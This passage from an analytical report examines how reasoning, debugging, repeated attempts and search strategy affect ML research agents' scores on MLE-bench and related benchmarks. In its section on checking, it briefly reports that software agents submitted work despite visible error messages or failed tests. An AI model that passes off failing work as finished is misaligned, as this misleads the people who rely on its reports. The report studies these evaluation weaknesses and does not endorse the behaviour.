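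## Debugging and checking: does reasoning make more runs work?

Longer reasoning could also raise scores by getting more of an agent's code to run. On MLE-bench in 2024, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came more from getting code to run than from better solutions. In 82.8% of its attempts, o1-preview made a submission that the grader could score, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o. Changing the scaffold can also produce such a gain. In a 2026 experiment, a scaffold change eliminated failed runs without any change to the model.

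### Valid submissions on MLE-bench

An attempt can win a medal only if its submission is valid, so the medal rate is the product of two other rates:

$$P(\text{medal}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{medal} \mid \text{valid})$$

The last column of the table divides the medal rates that Chan and colleagues published by their rates of valid submissions.

| Model and scaffold | Submitted a file | Valid submission | Medal rate | Medals per valid submission |
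|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 68.9% | 51.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 46.3% | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 65.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

o1-preview's medal rate was 1.94 times GPT-4o's, which splits into

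$$\frac{16.9}{8.7} = \frac{82.8}{54.9} \times \frac{20.4}{15.8} \approx 1.51 \times 1.29$$

The higher rate of valid submissions accounts for 62% of the gain on a log scale, where the two factors add up. In percentage points, its share depends on which factor changes first. Raising GPT-4o's rate of valid submissions to 82.8% first would increase its medal rate from 8.7% to 13.1%, which is 54% of the gain. If the quality of its submissions improved first, the higher rate of valid submissions would account for 69% of the gain.

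o1-preview made valid submissions more often than GPT-4o mostly because it submitted a file more often. GPT-4o submitted nothing in 29% of attempts, and o1-preview in less than 2%. Every script in AIDE is supposed to train a model, test it and write the submission file, so an attempt without a file probably never had a script that ran to the end. The gap was smaller among the files they submitted, since 84% of o1-preview's were valid and 78% of GPT-4o's.

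The 62% figure depends on the assumption that GPT-4o's failed attempts would have won medals as often as its valid ones if they had worked. GPT-4o probably failed more often on the harder competitions, where medals are rarer, so the true share may be lower. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of better debugging from that of writing code that worked the first time, or the effect of reasoning training from that of other differences between the two models.

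Changing the scaffold had a different effect from changing the model. GPT-4o won about twice as many medals with AIDE as with OpenHands, but its rates of valid submissions were similar (54.9% and 52.0%), so nearly all of the gain came from better submissions.

Many of the failures looked avoidable. Chan and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents did not always use the server that checks a submission's format, although the prompts encouraged them to. Some agents ended their runs early by running commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk. Agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run.

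### Newer models

If a model already makes valid submissions in 82.8% of attempts, making every submission valid would multiply its medal rate by at most 1.21. Some later systems are closer to 100%. R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1 made valid submissions 94.2% of the time, and Pro² Agent did so in all 75 competitions.

*MARS* (2026) provides the figures for the same calculation with two newer reasoning models in AIDE. Gemini 2.5 Pro made valid submissions in 68.9% of attempts and won medals in 15.6%. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro Preview were 55.6% and 17.8%:

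$$\frac{17.8}{15.6} = \frac{55.6}{68.9} \times \frac{32.0}{22.6} \approx 0.81 \times 1.41$$

Gemini 3 Pro won slightly more medals than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although fewer of its submissions were valid. These rates are multiples of 1/45, which would be consistent with three runs on each of the 15 high-complexity competitions. If so, Gemini 3 Pro won eight medals and Gemini 2.5 Pro won seven, a difference too small to show which was better.

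The same table lists published results for other systems. ML-Master with DeepSeek-R1 made valid submissions in 86.7% of attempts and won medals in 24.4%. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 made valid submissions in only 33.3% of attempts but won medals in 22.2%. At least on these competitions, some systems' valid submission rates are still far below 100%, but a system with a low rate can still win medals at a competitive rate.

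### Repair steps in search trees

The AIDE scaffold includes repair in its search. When a script crashes, AIDE can send the model the error message and request a short diagnosis and a corrected script. In the settings used for MLE-bench, AIDE prioritizes repairing broken scripts over improving the best working one.

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, measured how much of the search goes into such failures. They ran AIDE with GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, on nine tabular-data competitions, with ten two-hour runs on each. Only 54.7% of the scripts ran without error. Of the errors, 46% repeated ones the agent had already encountered elsewhere in the search tree.

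These repeats occur because AIDE shows an error message only to the model call that repairs the failing script, so other branches can make the same mistake, such as passing a library function an argument that newer versions no longer accept. Au and colleagues added a shared list of known errors and fixes, which the scaffold includes in later prompts. Repeats fell to 7.8% of errors, and the share of scripts that ran without error rose to 79.0%. Runs with a valid submission rose from 73 to all 90, and gold medals from 22 to 38.

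Ten of the 16 additional golds came from a single competition, in which AIDE had previously won none. On the other eight competitions, golds rose from 22 to 28 and valid submissions from 64 to 80, so the share of valid submissions that won gold barely changed (34% to 35%). Almost all of the gain on those eight therefore came from more runs producing valid submissions. The same list raised ML-Master's golds from 18 to 29 although all of its runs had already been valid, but ten of those 11 extra golds also came from one competition.

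The environment the code runs in can also matter. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran AIDE with o1-preview on MLE-bench Lite, using a faster GPU and a software image with the usual machine learning libraries. The agent's medal rate was 45.9%, about 11 points above the earlier published result. They did not report how much of the increase came from fewer crashes.

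They also changed the instructions and history that the scaffold gives the model. When repairing a script, the model could now see every earlier attempt to fix it, so that it would not keep undoing and redoing a change. R1's medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. This gain can't be credited to better repairs alone, because other changes encouraged more structured reasoning and more varied ideas, and the model wrote about twice as much text.

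Reasoning models also differ in how often their code fails. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun. In the scaffolds with repair steps, R1 produced more broken scripts than o3-mini, which suggests R1 was worse at fixing its mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most, and over time its broken scripts outnumbered its working ones. The models may also have attempted changes of different difficulty.

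Crash rates also depend on how researchers choose the programs. *MLE-World* (2026) studies whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment before it runs. Of its 1,700 agent-written programs, 1,094 (64%) crashed. The set contains nearly equal numbers of first drafts, improvements and repairs, probably because the researchers balanced it, so its crash rate may not be typical of a whole run.

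### Finding planted bugs

A fairer test of debugging gives every model the same broken code. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant bugs in working machine learning repositories, including 22 based on MLE-bench Lite competitions. The bugs could be anywhere from data loading to model evaluation. A second agent had to find and repair them without seeing the original code or a description of the bugs.

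With one bug per repository, the best of 14 models solved 95% of the tasks. In the hardest tier, with about 50 bugs, the best result was 9%. The individual bugs need not have been harder for this to happen. If an agent repairs each bug with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, its chance of repairing all 50 is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The best agent may therefore have fixed most of the bugs in the hardest tier and still failed nearly every task. An agent that fixed each bug with probability 0.98 would have a 36% chance of fixing all 50. These estimates are rough because real bugs can interact, but they suggest that a small improvement in debugging could make a large difference in a big project.

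The experiment also shows that valid-submission rates can miss bugs. In one repository, a single planted bug lowered the trained model's score below the Kaggle leaderboard median, but the code still ran and produced a score. Wu and colleagues therefore checked both whether performance recovered and whether the agent had repaired the code.

The 14 models differ in size and training as well as in reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Targeted training can help, however. Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on repair tasks from 200 other repositories and report that it then rivalled frontier models on their benchmark. Its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, which tests repairs to ordinary software, also rose from 24% to 33%.

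### What longer reasoning is used for

The most detailed evidence on how agents use extra reasoning comes from outside machine learning research. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is visible, on software repair, customer service and general tool use. They sorted its reasoning into eight kinds of work and compared four reasoning settings, from none to max.

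As effort increased, the share of reasoning devoted to deriving conclusions from information already at hand fell or stayed about the same. More went to work connected with the environment:

- retrieving information, such as reading a file
- interpreting what a tool returned
- verifying a result before any problem was apparent
- recovering from a failure.

Verification grew most on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs software, and retrieval grew most in customer service. The growth in verification fits Sun and colleagues' finding that agents check their work more at higher effort. Deriving's share of the reasoning fell, but the total amount may not have, because Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning at max effort as at low.

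Raising effort from low to high increased the overall success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it further to max brought no measurable improvement. Better checking may explain some of the gain, but the other kinds of work changed at the same time.

Zeng and colleagues examined whether earlier reasoning affects later actions by deleting parts of it from the record at selected points. They generated the next action 16 times from the full record and 16 times from the shortened one, then tested whether the two sets differed. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting all earlier reasoning changed the next action in 25.0% of turns. Deleting only the passages that a judge model had marked as waste, such as repeated information and filler, changed it in 3.0%. The test would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so removing the waste had no detectable effect on individual turns. On MCP-Atlas, a test of general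 tool use, the figures were 37.9% and 10.5%.

They also had software delete reasoning during the run, before the model chose its next action. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 solved 89.0% of tasks with its reasoning intact and 89.5% when the software removed the 41% marked as repetition or filler. Removing all of the reasoning lowered the score to 73.0%.

Nobody has shown that the same proportions hold in machine learning research, where checking a change can mean training a model for hours. An agent may have to decide from the code alone whether an experiment will work, which could make this kind of reasoning more valuable than it was in these tasks.

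An agent may also spend more time on recovery because more went wrong. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on SWE-bench Verified at the same effort in five scaffolds, and the share of its visible output devoted to recovery varied by about 20 percentage points. Three scaffolds started the agent in the wrong Python environment, which caused failed imports and repeated retries.

A longer recovery also does not always involve a better diagnosis. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names and reassigned seven of the names between tasks. An agent that had recorded what each name did could find a moved tool with six extra calls by following the chain of reassignments, whereas trying names at random would take about 14. Higher effort raised the success rate because agents searched more exhaustively, but they generally did not discover the shortcut.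 Such a search would be much less practical if each attempt were a training run.

### Checking the wrong thing

An informative check does not help if the agent ignores the result. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes software agents that submitted their work despite visible error messages or failed tests. A bad submission is harder to avoid when the check passes but does not measure what the grader measures. For example, MLE-bench's validation server accepts a file of useless predictions if the format is right.

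PaperBench evaluators rerun the agent's script on a fresh machine. If the agent installed a package by hand and left it out of the script, the omission would go unnoticed until that rerun. Such omissions may have contributed to PaperBench's low execution scores.

Testing on held-back training data is a better check on MLE-bench, but it becomes less reliable when an agent uses it to choose among many solutions. Suppose $n$ solutions are equally good and each validation score contains a random error $\sigma z_i$, where the $z_i$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The solution with the highest validation score will then look better than it is by an average of

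$$\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\max(z_1,\dots,z_n)]$$

This is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 solutions and $2.5\sigma$ for 100. The best validation score keeps rising as the agent tries more solutions, even if none of them is actually better.

Toledo and colleagues observed this kind of divergence in AIDE. Over 24 hours, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while the true medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. Choosing the final solution by its test score would have raised the medal rates of the agents they tested by 9 to 13 percentage points, which means the agents had often found a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one.

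The validation code may also contain a mistake. If the agent includes some of the held-back examples in the training data, its score will be too high, and running the same check again will give the same misleading result. More reasoning could help if it leads the agent to reread the code that splits the data.

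## Exploration: more attempts, longer runs and wider search

An agent can also win more medals by making more attempts. On MLE-bench in 2024, GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions when it had six attempts at each, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one. But extra attempts helped o1-preview just as much, raising its score to 34.1% with eight.

These are pass@k scores, in which any winning attempt counts. An agent that must choose one solution to submit gains less from extra attempts. In experiments at Meta in 2025, agents often chose the wrong one, and the rule for searching among solutions mattered less than the prompts used to write and improve them.

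### Six attempts with GPT-4o, one with o1-preview

Chan and colleagues found that pass@6 was roughly double pass@1 for both models.

Switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview roughly doubled the score, and so did allowing six attempts. Switching models and allowing eight attempts nearly quadrupled it, from 8.7% to 34.1%. With more attempts, o1-preview's score grew by about the same factor as GPT-4o's, and by about twice as many percentage points. This suggests that more attempts add to the gain from reasoning rather than only recovering the medals that reasoning wins at the first attempt, although part of o1-preview's gain may come from improvements other than reasoning training.

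The two models had nearly identical scores, 17.0% and 16.9%, but may have won different competitions. They also used different amounts of hardware time, since six attempts can take six times as many GPU-hours as one.

### Why repeated attempts run into a limit

If every attempt at every competition had the same independent 8.7% chance of a medal, GPT-4o would have done far better with six attempts:

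$$1-(1-0.087)^6 \approx 0.42$$

It reached 17.0%, below the calculated 42%. The same calculation for o1-preview with eight attempts gives 77%, but the observed rate was 34.1%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in the same competitions, where a second medal doesn't raise pass@k.

A simple model shows how strong the concentration is. Suppose a share $q$ of the competitions are within GPT-4o's reach, each with the same chance $p$ per attempt, and the rest are impossible for it. Then

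$$qp = 0.087, \qquad q\left[1-(1-p)^6\right] = 0.170 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.50,\; q \approx 0.17$$

GPT-4o would win about half of its attempts at 13 of the 75 competitions and none at the other 62. For o1-preview, the scores for one and eight attempts give $p \approx 0.49$ and $q \approx 0.34$, or about 26 competitions within its reach. In this model, o1-preview has twice as many such competitions as GPT-4o, but is no more reliable on those it can win.

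Real chances vary more than this. OpenAI's o1 system card reported 37% for o1-preview with ten attempts, above the predicted ceiling of 34%, so a few competitions probably offer a small chance of success. Others may offer almost none. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), the agents won no medals in most of the competitions held after 2022. More attempts would help little there unless the model or scaffold also improved.

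### Thinking and sampling at equal cost

The 2024 results don't include token counts for GPT-4o, so they can't show whether its six attempts cost more than one attempt with o1-preview. Sun and colleagues' results on long software tasks allow a better comparison because they include costs for the same model at two effort settings.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, two attempts at low effort solved 2.8% of tasks for $0.03 per task, and two at xhigh solved 70.6% for $0.43. The higher sum would pay for about 14 pairs of low-effort attempts. Resampling does best when every task has the same chance of success, and even then 14 pairs would solve only

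$$1-(1-0.028)^{14} \approx 0.33$$

Any concentration on easier tasks would lower that figure. The $0.03 cost is rounded, but allowing for rounding raises the ceiling only to about 38%. Longer reasoning was clearly the better use of money for this model.

The answer is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 59.6% of tasks with two low-effort attempts for $1.69 and 79.9% with two xhigh attempts for $6.04. The difference in cost would pay for several more low-effort attempts at the unsolved tasks. Eight low-effort attempts in all would solve at most 97%, so retries could do better or worse than longer reasoning, depending on whether the remaining failures are bad luck or tasks that Sol can't solve at low effort.

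Both comparisons assume a reliable grader that recognises a correct solution as soon as it appears, which favours resampling. They also come from ordinary software work, whereas in machine learning research each attempt may require its own training runs, which would increase the compute needed for resampling relative to reasoning.

### One long run instead of several

Agents can also spend more time on a single run. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and raised AIDE's limit from 500 to 5,000 solutions. They saved the agent's chosen solution every hour and graded it afterwards. The medal rate was 11.8%, compared with 8.7% for the standard 24 hours. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with one it wrongly rated higher.

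Four separate 24-hour attempts take about as long as the 100-hour run. Pass@4 must be at least 13.7%, since on average each additional attempt adds no more than the one before:

$$8.7 + \tfrac{3}{5}(17.0-8.7) \approx 13.7$$

Four attempts earned more medals than one long run. Part of that advantage comes from using the true grader to pick the best of the four, whereas AIDE had to choose the long run's solution without it. Separate attempts also start from scratch, so a poor early choice in one does not affect the others.

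Toledo and colleagues ran three agents for 90 hours on MLE-bench Lite, ten times per competition. AIDE's medal rate levelled off. An agent with the same greedy search but improved prompts reached about 53%, roughly 6 points above the best 24-hour result, and then declined. A tree-search agent with those prompts matched it for about 50 hours and then got worse. Validation scores kept rising, so the agents had no sign that their submissions were getting worse. In PaperBench, where agents have no such score to overfit, o1 also gained little from a longer run.

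A long run may be more useful if the agent can build on what it has learned. Chen and colleagues report that AiScientist, the system in which specialist agents share files, won medals in 81.8% of Lite attempts with both Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5. Under the same limits, the best competing scaffolds reached 77.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 65.2% with GLM-5. Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's medal rate by 31.8 points, equivalent to seven of the 22 competitions. This mostly hurt later rounds of improvement rather than the agents' ability to get a first version running.

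In a competition to detect insults in online comments, AiScientist completed 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours. Eighteen of those rounds improved its best validation score, which rose from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The true gain may be smaller, because the agent used the same score to select solutions.

Not every kind of memory helps. When Toledo and colleagues removed AIDE's running summary of earlier solutions, its medal rate barely changed. AiScientist's more detailed records may be more useful than AIDE's summary of designs and scores, but the two experiments also used different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the type of memory.

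### Choosing which solution to submit

The gap between pass@k and best-of-k depends on how often the agent chooses a winning attempt when it has one:

$$\text{best-of-}k = \text{pass@}k \times P(\text{chosen attempt wins} \mid \text{at least one wins})$$

Choosing one of GPT-4o's six attempts at random would bring the medal rate back to 8.7%, and always choosing the best would give 17.0%. Choosing by validation score would give 13.6% if it led to a medal-winning attempt in 80% of the competitions that had one. Hariri and colleagues explain that best-of-k performance can decline as $k$ grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one whose score is much too high.

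Kaggle medal thresholds make it harder to choose among attempts. In about 30% of MLE-bench competitions, and about half of those in Lite, the bronze threshold is within 3% of the best human score, according to Audran-Reiss and colleagues. Two solutions with nearly equal scores can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Repeated attempts may cross it partly by luck, and a validation score based on limited data is often too imprecise to identify which ones did.

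Toledo and colleagues measured how much agents lose within a single run by relying on validation scores. Their agents normally used these scores both to guide the search and to choose the final solution. When the researchers used true test scores for both steps instead, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points for a tree-search agent, 12.4 for an evolutionary one, 15 for a greedy one and 16.6 for AIDE.

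When validation scores guided the search and test scores were used only for the final choice, the gap disappeared for the tree-search and evolutionary agents and shrank by more than 60% for the greedy ones. Inaccurate validation scores harm greedy search more because it keeps building on whichever solution scores highest.

The gains from choosing by test score are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because an agent choosing among hundreds of solutions this way will sometimes pick one that was merely lucky on the test set. Submitting several solutions is a more realistic remedy. Toledo and colleagues found that grading the three solutions with the best validation scores, and counting only the best result, improved performance by about 10%.

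### How greedy, evolutionary and tree search work

Toledo and colleagues separated each agent's search policy from its operators, which are mostly prompts for drafting a new solution, repairing one, improving one or combining two. Scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the agent trains a model five times, tests it each time on a different fifth of the data and averages the results.

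- Greedy search writes five drafts, then repeatedly improves the working solution with the highest score.
- Evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of solutions. It picks parents at random, favouring those with higher scores, and either improves one parent or combines two. The new solutions replace the weakest.
- Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root of the tree and moves down one level at a time, balancing a branch's average score against how rarely it has been visited. At the end of the path, it writes several new versions, tests them and updates the averages of all the solutions above them.

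For Monte Carlo tree search, the choice at each level goes to the solution $v$, below its parent $u$, with the highest value of

$$h(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average score of the branch, $N$ counts visits and $c$ controls how much the search favours neglected branches. Toledo and colleagues normally used $c = 0.25$. Suppose the parent has 20 visits. A branch with an average of 0.80 and 12 visits gets a value of 0.92, and one with an average of 0.70 and 2 visits gets 1.01. The search therefore tries the weaker but less explored branch, where a greedy agent would probably have stayed with the stronger one.

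With AIDE's original operators, neither evolutionary search nor tree search beat greedy search, and changing $c$ from 0 to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. If the improvement prompt produces similar changes wherever the agent applies it, a better choice of where to apply it can't help much.

Toledo and colleagues then gave all three policies the improved operators, which had raised R1's medal rate with greedy search from 39.8% to 45.5%. With the same model and 20 runs per competition, tree search reached 47.7%. The new operators account for 5.7 percentage points of the total gain and the change of policy for 2.2. The standard error of the gap between greedy and tree search could be as large as 3.4 points, so the advantage of tree search may be due to chance. With o3, the two policies had similar medal rates, though the gold medal rate was 2.2 points higher with tree search.

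The ranking also depended on when the run stopped. With R1, the greedy and tree-search agents performed clearly differently after three hours but equally well by ten, and meaningful differences between the policies appeared only after 19 hours. Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per competition, and preferably 20, because rankings can change with fewer, but AiScientist's results come from three runs.

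In their 2026 comparison of six agents, all using GPT-5.4, Zou and colleagues also found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four. Their explanation is that greedy search works well when many possible changes lead to improvement, while wider search is more useful when few do. They built an agent that switches to wider exploration when progress stalls, and it outperformed all six. This supports their explanation, although they tested the new agent on the same benchmark that had suggested the explanation.

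Du and colleagues describe how AutoMLGen also starts borrowing between branches when a branch stops improving. This borrowing had raised its medal rate in a single run. Changing the information the model sees may therefore be more useful than changing only the rule for choosing a branch.

### Does a wider range of ideas help?

Audran-Reiss and colleagues, also at Meta, studied variety in about 11,000 MLE-bench runs with six models, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. They looked at the first drafts of each run, up to five per competition, and recorded the type of machine learning model that the agent planned to train. They then measured variety by the Shannon entropy,

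$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of drafts that use type $i$. An agent that divides its drafts equally among four types scores 2 bits. One that uses a single type for 70% of them and three others for 10% each scores 1.36.

Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals, and the number of different types an agent used within a single competition also correlated with its medal rate. The second measure avoids a problem with the first, which covers all 75 competitions together. An agent that always used one type for images and another for tables would seem varied by entropy even if its five drafts for each competition were alike, so the entropy result alone could simply mean that good agents match the method to the data.

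To test whether more varied drafts lead to better results, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran R1 on MLE-bench Lite with greedy search and with tree search, ten times per competition. The normal prompts showed the model its earlier drafts and asked for something different, starting with a simple solution and moving to more advanced ones. The altered prompts asked for similar ideas and dropped the progression. With the altered prompts, the share of competitions in which the drafts used no more than two types rose from 40% to 70%, and the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and 8.4 with tree search.

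About half of that loss came from two competitions, on converting written English and Russian text into its spoken form. The agents with less variety kept trying to use T5, a language model, and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried methods they could get to work. These two competitions are 9% of the 22 in the subset, so the medal rate on them must have fallen by about 40 points. On the other 20, the average loss was about 4 points, which could be chance.

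Variety therefore helped in this experiment mainly by reducing the risk that the agent would choose only methods it could not implement. A model that is better at debugging would need less variety. The altered prompts reduced variety, but they also removed the progression from simple to advanced solutions, which may have contributed to the harm. The experiment shows that forcing an agent to repeat itself is harmful, but it does not show that adding variety to the normal agent would help. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no clear effect on the medal rate.

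In the first version of FML-bench, from October 2025, Zou and colleagues tested agents on eight research problems, and on several of them the agents with more varied attempts improved more. Their 2026 study no longer found this link, and higher spending on compute did not predict better results either. The tasks in the first version were built on established research code. Agents that start from working code have less need to vary their attempts in case a first draft never runs, which may be why variety appears to matter more on MLE-bench, where agents write their code from scratch.

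### Do reasoning models explore more widely?

The three models that won the most medals in the study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues also produced the most varied drafts. o3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, all reasoning models, averaged 3.5 types in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for Llama Maverick, Devstral and Meta's CWM. This fits the idea that reasoning leads a model to consider more options, but all three leading models come from OpenAI, so other features of its training could explain the difference. The study did not compare one model at different effort settings.

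The scaffold also clearly affected the range of model types tried. With o3 in AIDE, decision trees and convolutional networks (a kind of neural network used mainly for images) accounted for 70% of the first drafts. In the scaffold that asked for varied ideas, it took four types to reach a similar share. Even with those prompts, R1 used no more than two types in 40% of competitions, so reasoning training alone does not guarantee a wide search.

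A wide search is not always the best use of time either. Across the six models, agents that spent longer on each working solution, including training time, won more medals. This correlation may exist partly because better models can build more complex solutions, but it still suggests that an agent can do worse by dividing a fixed amount of time among many small experiments.

Reasoning models can also commit to an approach too soon. In the six-day research projects, Claude Opus 4.8 began with several approaches but stopped exploring early, even at extra-high effort. The Kaggle scaffolds prevent this at the start of a run by requiring several drafts before the model can improve any of them. The same model could therefore explore widely in one scaffold and commit to its first promising idea in another.
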